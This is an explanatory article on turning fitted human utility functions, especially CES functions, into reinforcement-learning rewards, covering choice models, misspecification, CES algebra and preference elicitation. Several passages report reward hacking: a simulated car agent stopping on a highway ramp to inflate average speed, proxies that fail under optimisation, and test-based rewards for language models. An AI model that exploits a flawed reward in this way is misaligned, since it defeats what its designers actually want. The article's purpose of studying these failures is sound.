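# Building reinforcement-learning rewards from fitted human utility functions: constant elasticity of substitution and the specification problem

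## What does it mean to build a reward from a model of human preferences?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by giving it a number, called a reward, after each action and adjusting the program to increase the total. In a board game, the reward can be one for a win and zero for a loss. When the task is to do what a person wants, there is no such score, so the designer has to construct one. One way is to use a utility function, a formula that gives higher numbers to the things a person prefers. Economists have long fitted these functions to records of people's choices. A designer can fit one to a person's choices and use its output as the reward.

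Constant elasticity of substitution (CES) is a well-studied family of formulas for modeling preferences, in which a single parameter describes how readily a person trades one good for another. Any fitted formula is an approximation, and using it as a reward pushes an agent toward whatever scores highest, including where the approximation is bad.

### Agents, rewards and returns

Suppose a household assistant program has ten units of money each week to divide between food and heating, each of which costs one per unit. The program is the *agent*. The *state* is the situation in which it decides, here the weather, the food left in the freezer and the account balance. Its *action* is the split it picks, such as six units of food and four of heating, and its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. At the end of each week it receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The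 *return* is the sum of these rewards over time, usually with later ones discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, weekly rewards of 4, 6 and 5 give a return of 4 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 5 = 13.45.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Because this week's split changes next week's state (a full freezer carries over), a good policy may yield a lower reward now in exchange for higher ones later. The agent can only choose from the *feasible set*, the outcomes it can bring about, which here are the baskets costing ten or less.

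A reinforcement-learning algorithm maximises its reward without checking whether the reward is a good one. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, contrasts this reward, a known function specified from outside, with utility in economics, which the analyst has to recover from observed choices. A reward built from a preference model is therefore an uncertain estimate that the algorithm treats as known.

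An ordinal utility function represents only the order of a person's preferences, so scores of 10 and 5 for two baskets mean the same as scores of 1,000 and 5. A cardinal utility function also represents the sizes of the differences, so going from 0 to 5 is worth as much as going from 5 to 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Hicks and Allen argued in the 1930s for removing cardinal utility from economics, while Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, devised formal ways to represent magnitudes of preference. An agent that adds up rewards over many weeks uses the sizes of these differences even when the data don't determine them.

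### Four steps, and what can go wrong at each

The designer starts by collecting choices, for example by showing the resident pairs of baskets and recording which one they take. These choices may not reflect what the resident wants. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists several ways this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method developers use to train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers. The visual layout of the options affects what people pick. People's preferences also change while they label a long run of examples, although the model treats the labels as independent. Poor coverage is probably a worse problem. If the resident never sees a basket without heating, the data contain nothing about such baskets.

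Next the designer assumes a functional form, which really means two assumptions. One concerns utility, for instance that each unit of food adds a fixed number of points. The other concerns how utility turns into choices, since people are not perfectly consistent. The usual answer is the logit choice rule, under which the better option wins more often as its utility advantage grows:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

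An advantage of 1 gives the better basket a 73% chance of being chosen, and an advantage of 3 gives it a 95% chance. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) derives the rule by adding random noise from a particular distribution to the utility of each option, and notes that researchers first used such models to describe how people distinguish sensory stimuli and choose transport in cities. For pairs of options, the rule is called the Bradley–Terry model. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), it assumes that only differences in reward matter and that preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C), but real preferences violate both assumptions.

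*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows most clearly how much the choice rule matters. Most work on learning rewards from short clips of behaviour assumes that people prefer the clip containing more reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge each clip by how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not hit yet, and another a car that has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The first clip contains more reward, because the scrape reduces the reward in the second and the first car's crash lies outside the frame. Most people would presumably still prefer the second. When Knox and colleagues fitted both rules to the same human comparisons from a grid-world driving task, their rule predicted the choices better and tended to lead to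 policies that people's preferences favoured. However, it assumes that people can recognise good behaviour when they see it, which is less true where they lack expertise.

The designer then fits the function by picking the parameter values that make the recorded choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If the choices are few or noisy, the values will be off, and some features of the function stay undetermined however many choices there are. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the likelihood depends only on reward differences, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change how well the model fits. Fitted models also don't reproduce all the choices they learn from. Lambert and colleagues cite roughly 60 to 75% agreement between people and reward models in RLHF work from 2020 to 2022.

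Finally, the agent maximises the fitted function. Even a good estimate can go wrong at this step, because the agent searches the whole feasible set, including baskets that nobody compared. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, examined traffic control, pandemic response, blood-glucose regulation and RLHF. In all four, the training reward correlated with the true reward over the behaviour of an ordinary starting policy. After unrestrained training on it, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below the starting policy's level.

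### Rewards written by hand and rewards learned by a network

A designer who writes the reward by hand supplies both the formula and the numbers in it. Anybody can read the result, and writing it requires no data, but many goals are hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is far from clear which function to use.

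Even when a designer can write down a formula for the reward, it may be subtly wrong. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated cars merging onto a highway. They wanted short commutes but rewarded the agent for high average speed. Small policy networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down for it. Average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

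Hand-specified checks remain common in training language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards from unit tests and mathematics checkers, which score only the final answer, not how the model reached it.

In a neural reward model, the data determine much more of the reward function. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and trained a network to predict which clip they would prefer, while an agent learned using the network's output as its reward. With 700 comparisons, the agent nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. With 900, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. For chatbots, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number.

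Formally, this is still the economist's procedure. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the standard pipeline as maximum-likelihood fitting of a parametric reward under a random utility model, and a CES study does the same with a far smaller formula. A CES function of two goods has two free numbers, so a designer can read them, show the resident what they imply about an untested basket, and ask whether that sounds right. If the form is wrong, its errors will follow a regular pattern. A large network can fit almost any pattern in the comparisons, but its scores for options unlike those compared don't follow from any assumption that a person could inspect and reject.

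Christiano and colleagues used a flexible reward model to train an agent on the video game Pong, and the agent still sometimes failed. When they gathered comparisons only at the start of training, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies. They concluded that designers should keep collecting comparisons while the agent learns. This would fix the first step of the procedure, and it would also help if the reward model were a two-parameter formula.

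### Cost, reward and preference

The RLHF literature took its idea of preference from economics, and Lambert and colleagues argue that it conflated cost, reward and preference along the way. A *cost*, in control engineering, is a quantity such as the energy a machine uses, and an engineer can say what the best achievable figure would be. *Reward* comes from the psychology of animal conditioning, where it marks how good an action was. A *preference* is a person's judgement that one thing is better than another. Reinforcement-learning algorithms expect a stable function that returns the same number whenever the same action follows the same state, but human preferences drift, depend on context and differ between people. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert finds a similar confusion over the word "value", which half the field uses to mean expected future reward and the other half to mean a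 moral principle.

Reducing preferences to a single number is justified by a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that a person whose choices among gambles meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Lambert and colleagues doubt that the people who label RLHF data meet these conditions. Their case is historical and conceptual, so it doesn't measure how much harm comes from reducing preferences to a single number. Their concern about averaging conflicting tastes also doesn't apply to the household assistant, which serves one person. Their point that preferences change over time still applies. A resident who answered the questions in June and wants more heating in January has not made a mistake, but a formula that leaves out the season will treat the January choice as noise.

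### The specification problem

*True utility* is the function that would rank outcomes as the person does. It is a modelling assumption, since nobody observes it, and Lambert and colleagues cite behavioural economists who doubt that preferences exist in the required sense. The *proxy reward* is the function the agent maximises. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between the two. Wang and colleagues define a proxy as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's ranking.

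Suppose the resident's true utility is food multiplied by heating, so a basket lacking either is worthless. The designer instead models utility as a sum, with 1.1 points per unit of food and 1 per unit of heating. The resident has made three choices.

| Basket chosen (food, heating) | Basket refused | True utility | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | (3, 5) | 20 against 15 | 9.5 against 8.3 |
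| (4, 6) | (6, 3) | 24 against 18 | 10.4 against 9.6 |
| (5, 5) | (7, 2) | 25 against 14 | 10.5 against 9.7 |

The proxy orders every pair correctly. The agent has ten units to spend and maximises the proxy. Each unit moved from heating to food raises the proxy reward by 0.1, so the agent buys ten units of food and no heating, for a proxy reward of 11. The true utility of that basket is zero, the lowest utility the agent could get with its budget.

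The specification problem is that the proxy can agree with the person on every comparison collected and still give the highest rank to a feasible outcome the person would reject. A single question comparing (5, 5) with (10, 0) would have exposed the error, but a designer has to suspect the problem already to ask it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a comparable case for RLHF, in which the reward looks predictive in training but maximising it lowers the rate of outputs that people would accept.

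A proxy reward can differ from a person's true preferences without doing harm. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of cleaned rooms, but one that counts only the attic can, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

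Misspecification comes in three kinds. The parameters can be wrong, as when the formula has the right form but puts too much weight on food. The functional form can be wrong, as in the table, where the designer's formula adds quantities that the resident's utility function multiplies. Or the function can leave out something the resident cares about, such as the noise of the boiler at night.

Pan and colleagues sort their examples differently, into misweighting, ontological errors (using a different measure for the same concept, such as speed instead of commuting time) and errors of scope (measuring only some of the roads). They built nine flawed rewards across four simulated environments, and five of them led to policies with low true reward. Only one of the four misweighted rewards did so, compared with four of the other five. Misweighting was therefore much safer in this set, but nine hand-built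 cases are too few to estimate general failure rates.

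## What does a CES utility function say about a person?

Both formulas in the household example belong to the CES family. Multiplying food by heating ranks baskets exactly as a CES function with ρ = 0 and equal weights does. The designer's sum, with 1.1 points for food and 1 for heating, is a CES function with ρ = 1 and weights of about 0.52 and 0.48. With the right questions, the designer could have found the resident's true utility by fitting the whole family instead of assuming a sum. But fitting the family also requires several assumptions about the resident, some of them quite strong.

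### The formula and its origin

For a basket containing the quantities x₁ to xₙ of n goods, CES utility is

U(x) = (a₁x₁^ρ + … + aₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive and sum to 1, and ρ is at most 1. The formula raises each quantity to the power ρ, averages the results using the weights, and then undoes the power. Bergstrom (2015), in *Lecture Notes on Elasticity of Substitution*, points out that the whole family therefore consists of weighted means: the ordinary average at ρ = 1, the geometric mean in the limit as ρ goes to 0, the harmonic mean at ρ = −1. The utility of a basket always lies between its smallest and its largest quantity, and doubling every quantity doubles it. The cap on ρ is there because above 1 the formula would favour extremes, so that with equal weights two units of one good would beat one unit of each.

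Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow proposed the formula in 1961 to describe production rather than people's preferences. Their x's were capital and labour, and U was an industry's output. *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (Biddle, 2020) credits their paper with introducing the formula to economics, although *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions* (Nerlove, 1967) lists earlier uses by Solow and by Swan in 1956 and perhaps by Dickinson in 1954. The 1961 paper also contained a theorem that if the elasticity of substitution is the same constant for every pair of inputs, the function must be either the power formula above or its limit at ρ = 0, apart from rescalings that leave the ranking unchanged.

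Consumer theory had reached the same family by a different argument. *Additive Utility Functions and Linear Engel Curves* (1971) calls it the Bergson family, after Abram Bergson (Baujard's *Abram Bergson* (2013) lists his 1936 paper on proportional spending under his earlier name, Burk). According to the 1971 paper, a person must have a utility function of this kind if a sum with one term per good can represent their preferences and they divide their budget in the same proportions however large it is. These two conditions are probably the most useful way to see what a designer assumes about a resident by choosing CES.

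### From the formula to a purchase

The *marginal rate of substitution* (MRS) is the amount of good 2 that a person would give up for a little more of good 1, per unit gained. It equals the ratio of the two marginal utilities. When we differentiate U, the outer power contributes the same factor to both, so it cancels and leaves

MRS = (a₁/a₂)(x₁/x₂)^(ρ−1)

Suppose the resident has four units of food and one of heating, with equal weights. At ρ = 0.5, they would trade at a rate of half a unit of heating per unit of food. At ρ = −1, the rate is one sixteenth, because more food does little to make up for scarce heating. At ρ = 1, the rate is one, regardless of how much food and heating they have.

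Taking logarithms gives ln MRS = ln(a₁/a₂) − (1 − ρ) ln(x₁/x₂). If the MRS rises by one per cent, x₁/x₂ falls by 1/(1 − ρ) per cent. This number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 2 at ρ = 0.5, 1 at ρ = 0 and 0.5 at ρ = −1.

Now give the person a budget and prices p₁ and p₂. If the MRS were above p₁/p₂, they could gain by buying a little more of good 1 and a little less of good 2, so at the best affordable basket the two are equal (when the person buys some of each). Rearranging gives the demand rule:

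x₁/x₂ = (a₁p₂ / a₂p₁)^σ

*Lecture Notes on Constant Elasticity Functions* (Rutherford, 2002) gives the quantity of each good a person buys. With a budget of M, the person buys (a₁/p₁)^σ M / (a₁^σ p₁^(1−σ) + a₂^σ p₂^(1−σ)) units of good 1. Suppose the resident has ten units of money and equal weights, and the price of heating doubles from 1 to 2 while food stays at 1.

| ρ | σ | Food bought | Heating bought | Share of budget spent on heating |
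|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.67 | 1.67 | 33% |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 4.14 | 2.93 | 59% |
| −∞ (limit) | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 67% |

Before the price change, all of these residents would have chosen five units of each, so a designer who has only seen purchases at the old prices can't tell them apart. After the change, spending on heating falls if σ is above 1 and rises if σ is below 1, so whether spending rises or falls shows the sign of ρ.

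### What ρ does to a basket

At ρ = 1 the goods are perfect substitutes, like two brands of table salt. The buyer is always willing to trade one for the other at the same rate, so they buy only the brand that is better value.

At ρ = 0 the formula divides by zero, so we take the limit as ρ goes to 0. Taking logs gives ln U = ln(Σ aᵢxᵢ^ρ)/ρ. The denominator goes to 0, and so does the numerator, because the weights sum to 1. We can therefore use L'Hôpital's rule, differentiating both with respect to ρ, and the limit is ln U = Σ aᵢ ln xᵢ. This is the Cobb–Douglas function, which for two goods is U = x₁^a₁ x₂^a₂. A person with this utility spends a fixed share of the budget on each good, equal to its weight. For example, they might always spend 30% of their leisure money on cinema tickets and 70% on restaurants, whatever either costs.

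As ρ goes to minus infinity, utility becomes the smallest quantity in the basket, and the goods are perfect complements. The usual example is left and right shoes, since a third left shoe is no use to someone with two right ones. The weights disappear in this limit, so they can't represent a bicycle's need for two wheels per frame, and a designer would have to count the wheels in pairs.

With equal weights, the utilities of three baskets that each contain two units in total are as follows.

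| Basket | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

For example, at ρ = 0.5 the basket (2, 0) scores (0.5 × √2 + 0)² = 0.5. At ρ = −1 the formula would divide by zero, so Bergstrom sets the value to 0, which is also its limit as the amount of the missing good approaches zero.

The balanced basket scores 1 at every value of ρ, so ρ matters only when a basket is unbalanced. It also determines whether plenty of one good can make up for having none of the other. At ρ = 0.5, four units of food and no heating are as good as one unit of each. At ρ = 0.1 it takes 1,024 units of food, and when ρ is zero or negative no amount is enough.

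### Reading the weights

The weights depend on the units in which goods are measured, so they can't be read simply as the importance of each good. Suppose a designer fits equal weights with food in kilograms, then switches to grams. Each food quantity is now 1,000 times larger, so to keep the same preferences the designer must multiply food's weight by 1,000^(−ρ) and rescale both weights to sum to 1. Food's weight drops from 0.5 to about 0.03 if ρ = 0.5, rises to 0.999 if ρ = −1, and stays at 0.5 only if ρ = 0. The resident's tastes don't change, and neither do ρ and σ, because an elasticity compares percentages.

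One way to make the weights easy to interpret is to divide each quantity by its amount in a reference basket, such as what the resident bought last month. If the resident chose that basket freely and the formula is right, each weight equals the share of last month's budget spent on that good.

### Sums of isoelastic utilities

Many models of saving and risk use the *isoelastic* utility of a single quantity, x^ρ/ρ, or ln x when ρ is 0. It is also called constant relative risk aversion, because a person with this utility would put the same fraction of their wealth at risk whether rich or poor. The coefficient of relative risk aversion is 1 − ρ, which equals 1/σ.

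Add up one such term for each good, with weights:

V(x) = Σ aᵢxᵢ^ρ/ρ = U(x)^ρ/ρ

The second equality follows from the definition of U. For any ρ other than 0, U^ρ/ρ rises whenever U rises, so V and U rank all baskets identically. Dividing by ρ matters when ρ is negative, because U^ρ then falls as U rises and the undivided sum would rank the baskets backwards. At ρ = 0, the weighted sum of logarithms gives the same ranking as U. A designer who uses a sum of isoelastic utilities with a common exponent has therefore chosen CES preferences, perhaps without noticing. The "goods" can also be the amounts consumed in successive weeks. If their weights shrink by the discount factor each week, V has the same form as a return.

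U and V can rank gambles differently. Take ρ = −1 and offer the resident either (1.8, 1.8) for certain or a coin toss between (1, 1) and (3, 3). The expected value of U is 1.8 for the sure basket and 2 for the coin toss, so maximising expected U means choosing the toss. The expected values of V are −0.56 and −0.67, so maximising expected V means choosing the sure basket. U and V rank sure baskets in the same order, so choices between those baskets can't show which function is right. V also links two traits that may be unrelated. A resident who insists on a balance of food and heating has a low σ, and under V a low σ also implies caution about gambles.

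### When the goods are people's payoffs

Economists also use the formula to describe how a person divides money between themselves and others. The quantities become payoffs, each weight becomes the concern for one person, and ρ expresses how much the chooser dislikes inequality. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, gave 176 economics students a series of decisions in which they divided tokens with an anonymous partner, and varied what a token was worth to each of the two. They wrote utility as

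U = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Three extreme settings correspond to familiar moral positions. With a = 1, the chooser is selfish. With ρ = 1 and a = ½, the chooser is a utilitarian, who maximises the total payoff regardless of who gets it. As ρ approaches minus infinity, only the smaller payoff counts, which Andreoni and Miller call Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. Two of the decisions in their experiment involved dividing 40 tokens, and the three types would end up with the following payoffs in points.

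| Chooser | Token worth 1 to self, 3 to other | Token worth 3 to self, 1 to other |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 40 for self, 0 for other | 120 for self, 0 for other |
| Utilitarian | 0 for self, 120 for other | 120 for self, 0 for other |
| Rawlsian | 30 for self, 30 for other | 30 for self, 30 for other |

A utilitarian and a selfish person would make the same choice in the second decision. Across all their decisions, 40 students exactly fitted the selfish pattern, 11 the utilitarian and 25 the Rawlsian.

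The other students fell in between, and for them the two parameters interact. For those closest to the Rawlsian pattern, the pooled estimates were a = 0.65 and ρ = −0.35, so σ is 0.74 (Andreoni and Miller report it with a minus sign). When passing a token triples its value, the demand rule predicts that such a person keeps about 27 points and the other person receives about 38, even though the first person puts more weight on their own payoff. A designer who read a as the fraction of the points the person wants to keep would predict the wrong split.

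CES is useful here mainly because it has two parameters. Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv use them to separate fair-mindedness, the trade-off between oneself and others, from the trade-off between equality and efficiency. The spending rule is the same as in the heating example. As giving gets more expensive, a chooser with negative ρ spends a larger share of the budget on the other person, to protect equality, while one with positive ρ spends a smaller share. Both payoffs are in money, so the problem with units doesn't arise.

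The formula cannot represent spite, because utility never falls when somebody's payoff rises. Andreoni and Miller gave 34 students the chance to shrink both their own payoff and another person's, and eight did so, mostly when the other person was due to get more.

### What the formula rules out

*Satiation.* For any finite ρ, more of a good always raises the utility of a basket that contains some of everything. A resident who likes the flat at 20 degrees doesn't want it at 35, but if heating were free, an agent maximising CES utility would never stop heating. The simplest fix is to change the formula's inputs, for example by counting heating only up to the amount that keeps the flat at 20 degrees.

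*Minimum needs.* Suppose the resident needs four units of food a week to stay healthy. CES has no parameter for this minimum. At ρ = 0 with equal weights, a basket of 0.01 units of food and 2,500 of heating scores 5, the same as five units of each. A negative ρ helps. At ρ = −1, a basket with 0.01 units of food cannot score above 0.02. But if heating changes in the same proportion as food, CES still treats a cut from four units of food to three like a cut from eight to six, although only the first cut makes the resident ill.

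When ρ is below 1, the MRS grows without limit as a good runs out, so a person with positive weights on every good buys at least a little of each at any price. The function therefore can't describe a resident who turns the heating off in July but would turn it on if it were nearly free.

A CES utility function can't represent a person whose spending proportions change with wealth. The budget doesn't appear in the demand rule for x₁/x₂, so someone who splits ten units of money equally between food and heating would split a thousand the same way. Real households spend a smaller share on food as they get richer. *Additive Utility Functions and Linear Engel Curves* accepts proportional spending as a convenient simplification in models of saving over time, but finds that it has "little merit even as a first approximation" for studying demand.

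The standard way to account for minimum needs and changing proportions is the Stone–Geary function, which subtracts a required amount γᵢ from each quantity before applying Cobb–Douglas: U = (x₁ − γ₁)^a₁ (x₂ − γ₂)^a₂. The person first buys the required amounts and then splits the remaining money in fixed shares. Say the resident needs four units of food and one of heating, both at a price of 1, with equal weights. With ten units of money, the resident has five left after the necessities and buys 6.5 units of food and 3.5 of heating in total. With twenty, they buy 11.5 and 8.5, and the share spent on food falls from 65% to 57.5%. Designers can subtract required amounts inside a CES function in the same way. This adds a parameter for each good, and the function has no sensible value for baskets below the minimum, which is a problem if the agent might produce one. But when Andreoni and Miller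 tried the corresponding demand model on their in-between students, plain CES fitted better.

The CES formula generally doesn't work with negative quantities. At ρ = 0.5, for example, entering a debt would mean taking the square root of a negative number. The designer has to enter something people dislike, such as boiler noise, as a good, such as hours of quiet. This requires choosing a zero point, and the choice matters because CES preferences depend on proportions. Two extra hours of quiet are a large proportional gain if the designer counts only the hours from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., but a small one over the whole week. Temperature has the same problem, since 20°C is twice 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and 68 isn't twice 50.

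*Different substitutability for different pairs.* With three or more goods, one σ applies to every pair. If the flat has both gas and electric heating, the resident will happily swap one for the other, but neither replaces food, and a single σ can't fit both cases. The sum form also means that the trade-off between two goods never depends on a third, yet how much milk someone would give up for a glass of juice may well depend on how much cereal they have.

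Nested CES deals with the heating problem by putting one CES function inside another. The designer first combines gas and electric heating into a quantity called warmth, with ρ = 0.9, for example, which gives σ = 10. A second CES function then combines warmth with food, with ρ = −1 and σ = 0.5. With three goods, this takes four free parameters instead of three. The designer also has to decide which goods belong together before fitting the model, and a bad grouping forces the wrong goods to share an elasticity. An electric blanket, for example, could be grouped with electric heating or with bedding.

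## What can human choices tell us about the parameters?

A designer who has chosen a CES function for the resident still needs values for the weights and for ρ. Economists estimate both from how people's purchases respond to prices, and computer scientists have written algorithms that choose which baskets to ask people about. With either method, the choices have to include some unusual baskets, and the designer has to assume something about how people make mistakes.

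### Changing the price

After taking logarithms, the demand rule for two goods is a straight line:

ln(x₁/x₂) = σ ln(a₁/a₂) + σ ln(p₂/p₁)

The slope gives σ, and the height of the line at equal prices then gives the weights. Suppose the resident buys five units each of food and heating at equal prices, then 6.67 of food and 1.67 of heating after the price of heating doubles. The ratio of food to heating rises from 1 to 4, so σ = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2 and ρ = 0.5. The equal quantities at equal prices show that the weights are equal.

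If prices never change, we can't determine even the weights. A resident who buys twice as much food as heating at equal prices could have σ = 1 and weights of 0.67 and 0.33, or σ = 0.5 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Small price changes don't help much. If the ratio of purchases after a price doubles is off by up to 10% in either direction, the estimate of ρ falls between 0.46 and 0.53. With the same error after a price rise of only 10%, the estimate could fall anywhere between −0.12 and 0.67.

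This is why Andreoni and Miller varied what a token was worth. Most of their 176 students faced eight budgets, in which they gave up between a third of a point and three points for each point the other person received. In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007) had 76 subjects make 50 decisions each, enough to fit a separate CES function to each subject. For each decision, the subject picked a point on a randomly drawn budget line on a computer screen.

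People often give nothing, which makes the logarithm of the ratio undefined. CES with ρ below 1 and positive weights also never predicts a zero. The usual fix is a censored regression, which treats a zero as the choice of someone who would have given less if they could.

### Is there a utility function to find?

Before fitting a formula, a designer can check whether any utility function fits the choices. Suppose the resident buys basket x when basket y would have cost no more. Economists then call x *directly revealed preferred* to y. If a chain of such comparisons leads from x to z, they call x *revealed preferred* to z. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, the resident never buys y when x would have cost strictly less. Afriat's theorem (1967) shows that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some increasing, concave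 utility function accounts for all of them.

For example, food costs 1 per unit and heating 2 in the first week, and the resident spends 10 on two units of food and four of heating. The next week the prices swap, and the resident spends 10 on four units of food and two of heating. Each basket would have cost only 8 in the week when the resident bought the other one, so the two purchases violate GARP. The standard measure of a violation's severity is how far the budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears, which here is 20%.

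In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, 18 of the 176 students violated GARP, most of them only slightly, and Andreoni and Miller counted over 98% of the students as consistent with maximising some utility function. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits set a harder test with fifty budgets, and most of their subjects still came close to passing. But GARP tests only whether choices are consistent, so a resident who always buys too little heating because they misread the meter can pass it.

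People who choose consistently still differ a lot. Some students were exactly selfish, utilitarian or Rawlsian. Andreoni and Miller grouped the students who came close to one of these patterns and fitted one CES function to each group. The near-Rawlsian group had a negative ρ, while the near-selfish group had a = 0.76 and ρ = 0.62, and the near-utilitarian group had a = 0.58 and ρ = 0.67. If each of 40 tokens is worth one point to the chooser and three to the other person, the near-selfish function implies keeping about 31 points and giving 28. If each token is worth three points to the chooser and one to the other person, it implies giving less than one point. The same person could therefore look generous or selfish in a single decision, depending on what the tokens are worth to each person.

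### Letting an algorithm choose the questions

An adaptive method chooses each question based on the answers so far. Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *Step-DAD*, describe the usual criterion, *expected information gain*. This is how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the parameters, averaged over the answers the person might give.

CES preferences are a common test case for these methods. In the version used by Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning*, a participant compares two baskets, z and z′, each with up to 100 units of three goods, and rates how strongly they prefer one to the other on a scale from 0 to 1. The unknowns are ρ, the weights and a sensitivity u, which sets how strongly the ratings respond to differences in utility. The model produces a rating in four steps:

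1. Compute the CES utilities U(z) and U(z′) from ρ and the weights.
2. Multiply the difference U(z) − U(z′) by u.
3. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.005 × u × (1 + d), where d is the distance between the baskets. Very different baskets are harder to compare, so the noise is larger. Call the result η.
4. Convert η to a rating with the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^−η), and cut off values extremely close to 0 or 1.

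To get the likelihood of a rating r, the algorithm computes η = ln(r/(1 − r)) and finds the probability density of η, given the mean from step 2 and the noise from step 3. (Converting this to the density of r multiplies it by a factor that is the same for every candidate ρ, so it doesn't affect the comparison.) The algorithm then multiplies the likelihoods of all the answers by a *prior*, the probabilities it gave to the parameter values before any answers arrived, and rescales the result to get the updated probabilities.

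When the resident compares (10, 10) with (20, 0), with equal weights on the two goods and u = 0.2, the rating depends strongly on ρ. If ρ is 0.5, the utilities are 10 and 5, so η averages 1 and the rating will be about 0.73. If ρ is 0.9, the second basket is worth 9.26 and the rating will be about 0.54. Noise moves the rating by only about 0.003, so one answer is enough to tell which of the two values is right. Comparing (10, 10) with (11, 9) would instead produce ratings of about 0.5013 and 0.5003, which are harder to tell apart because the noise is about 0.0006. An algorithm that maximises expected information gain would therefore choose the first comparison. It would also avoid pairs with very different values, because their ratings would be at the end of the scale for every plausible ρ.

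Barlas and Salako (2025), in *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design*, trained agents to ask ten questions of this kind and compared the results with those from random questions. They measured the information gained in nats. With each extra nat, the updated beliefs give the true parameters about 2.7 times as much probability, on geometric average. Random questions yielded between 11.1 and 12.0 nats and the best agents' questions at least 14.1, which makes that probability at least seven times as high as with random questions. The agents still did better than random questions when the researchers doubled a noise parameter after training.

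In real interviews, people get confused when the baskets change drastically from one question to the next, so Guo and colleagues limited the total change in quantities over the interview. With a limit of 100 units, a method that planned one question ahead gained 7.0 nats, compared with 5.3 for the same method without planning and 4.9 for the best earlier method. Planning three questions ahead did slightly worse than planning one ahead, probably because errors in the approximate beliefs built up. The limit makes ρ harder to learn, since changing one basket from (50, 50, 50) to (100, 0, 50) would use all 100 units.

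Both studies simulated their participants with the same CES formula that the algorithm assumed, or a slight variation on it. The results therefore show how fast an algorithm learns when its model is about right. Hedman and colleagues point out that a wrong model harms this kind of method in two ways, because the designer uses the model both to simulate answers during training and to judge which questions are informative. Their method retrains the questioner partway through the interview on the answers given so far. This helps when the answers are unlike those in training, but the retraining still relies on the same formula.

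### A prior that excludes complements

Guo and colleagues draw ρ from a Beta(1,1) distribution, which is uniform between 0 and 1. They probably chose it for convenience, since the formula then works for baskets that lack a good, but it also restricts σ to values above 1. A person with ρ = −1 has zero prior probability, and multiplying zero by a likelihood leaves zero, so the posterior probability stays at zero however many questions the person answers. The prior would exclude all 25 Rawlsian students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment, as well as the function fitted to the near-Rawlsian group.

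Suppose the resident's true ρ is −1, with equal weights. The basket (1.9, 0.1) is then worth 0.19 to them. The lowest value the prior allows for this basket, as ρ approaches 0, is 0.44, more than twice as much. Asking more questions would make the algorithm increasingly confident that ρ is just above 0.

This is easy to fix in a model for real people. For example, a designer could give ln σ a normal distribution with mean 0, so that substitutes and complements are equally probable. The designer could also use the formula's limits to handle baskets with a missing good.

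### Balanced baskets say little about extreme ones

Even with a better prior, ordinary choices may not contain the information needed to estimate the parameters. With equal weights, a basket's value depends on ρ.

| Basket | Utility at ρ = −1 | Utility at ρ = 0.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0.9) | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.007 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 0.750 | 0.933 | 0.183 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

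For a nearly balanced basket (1 + d, 1 − d), utility is approximately 1 − (1 − ρ)d²/2. Halving the imbalance d therefore cuts the effect of ρ to about a quarter.

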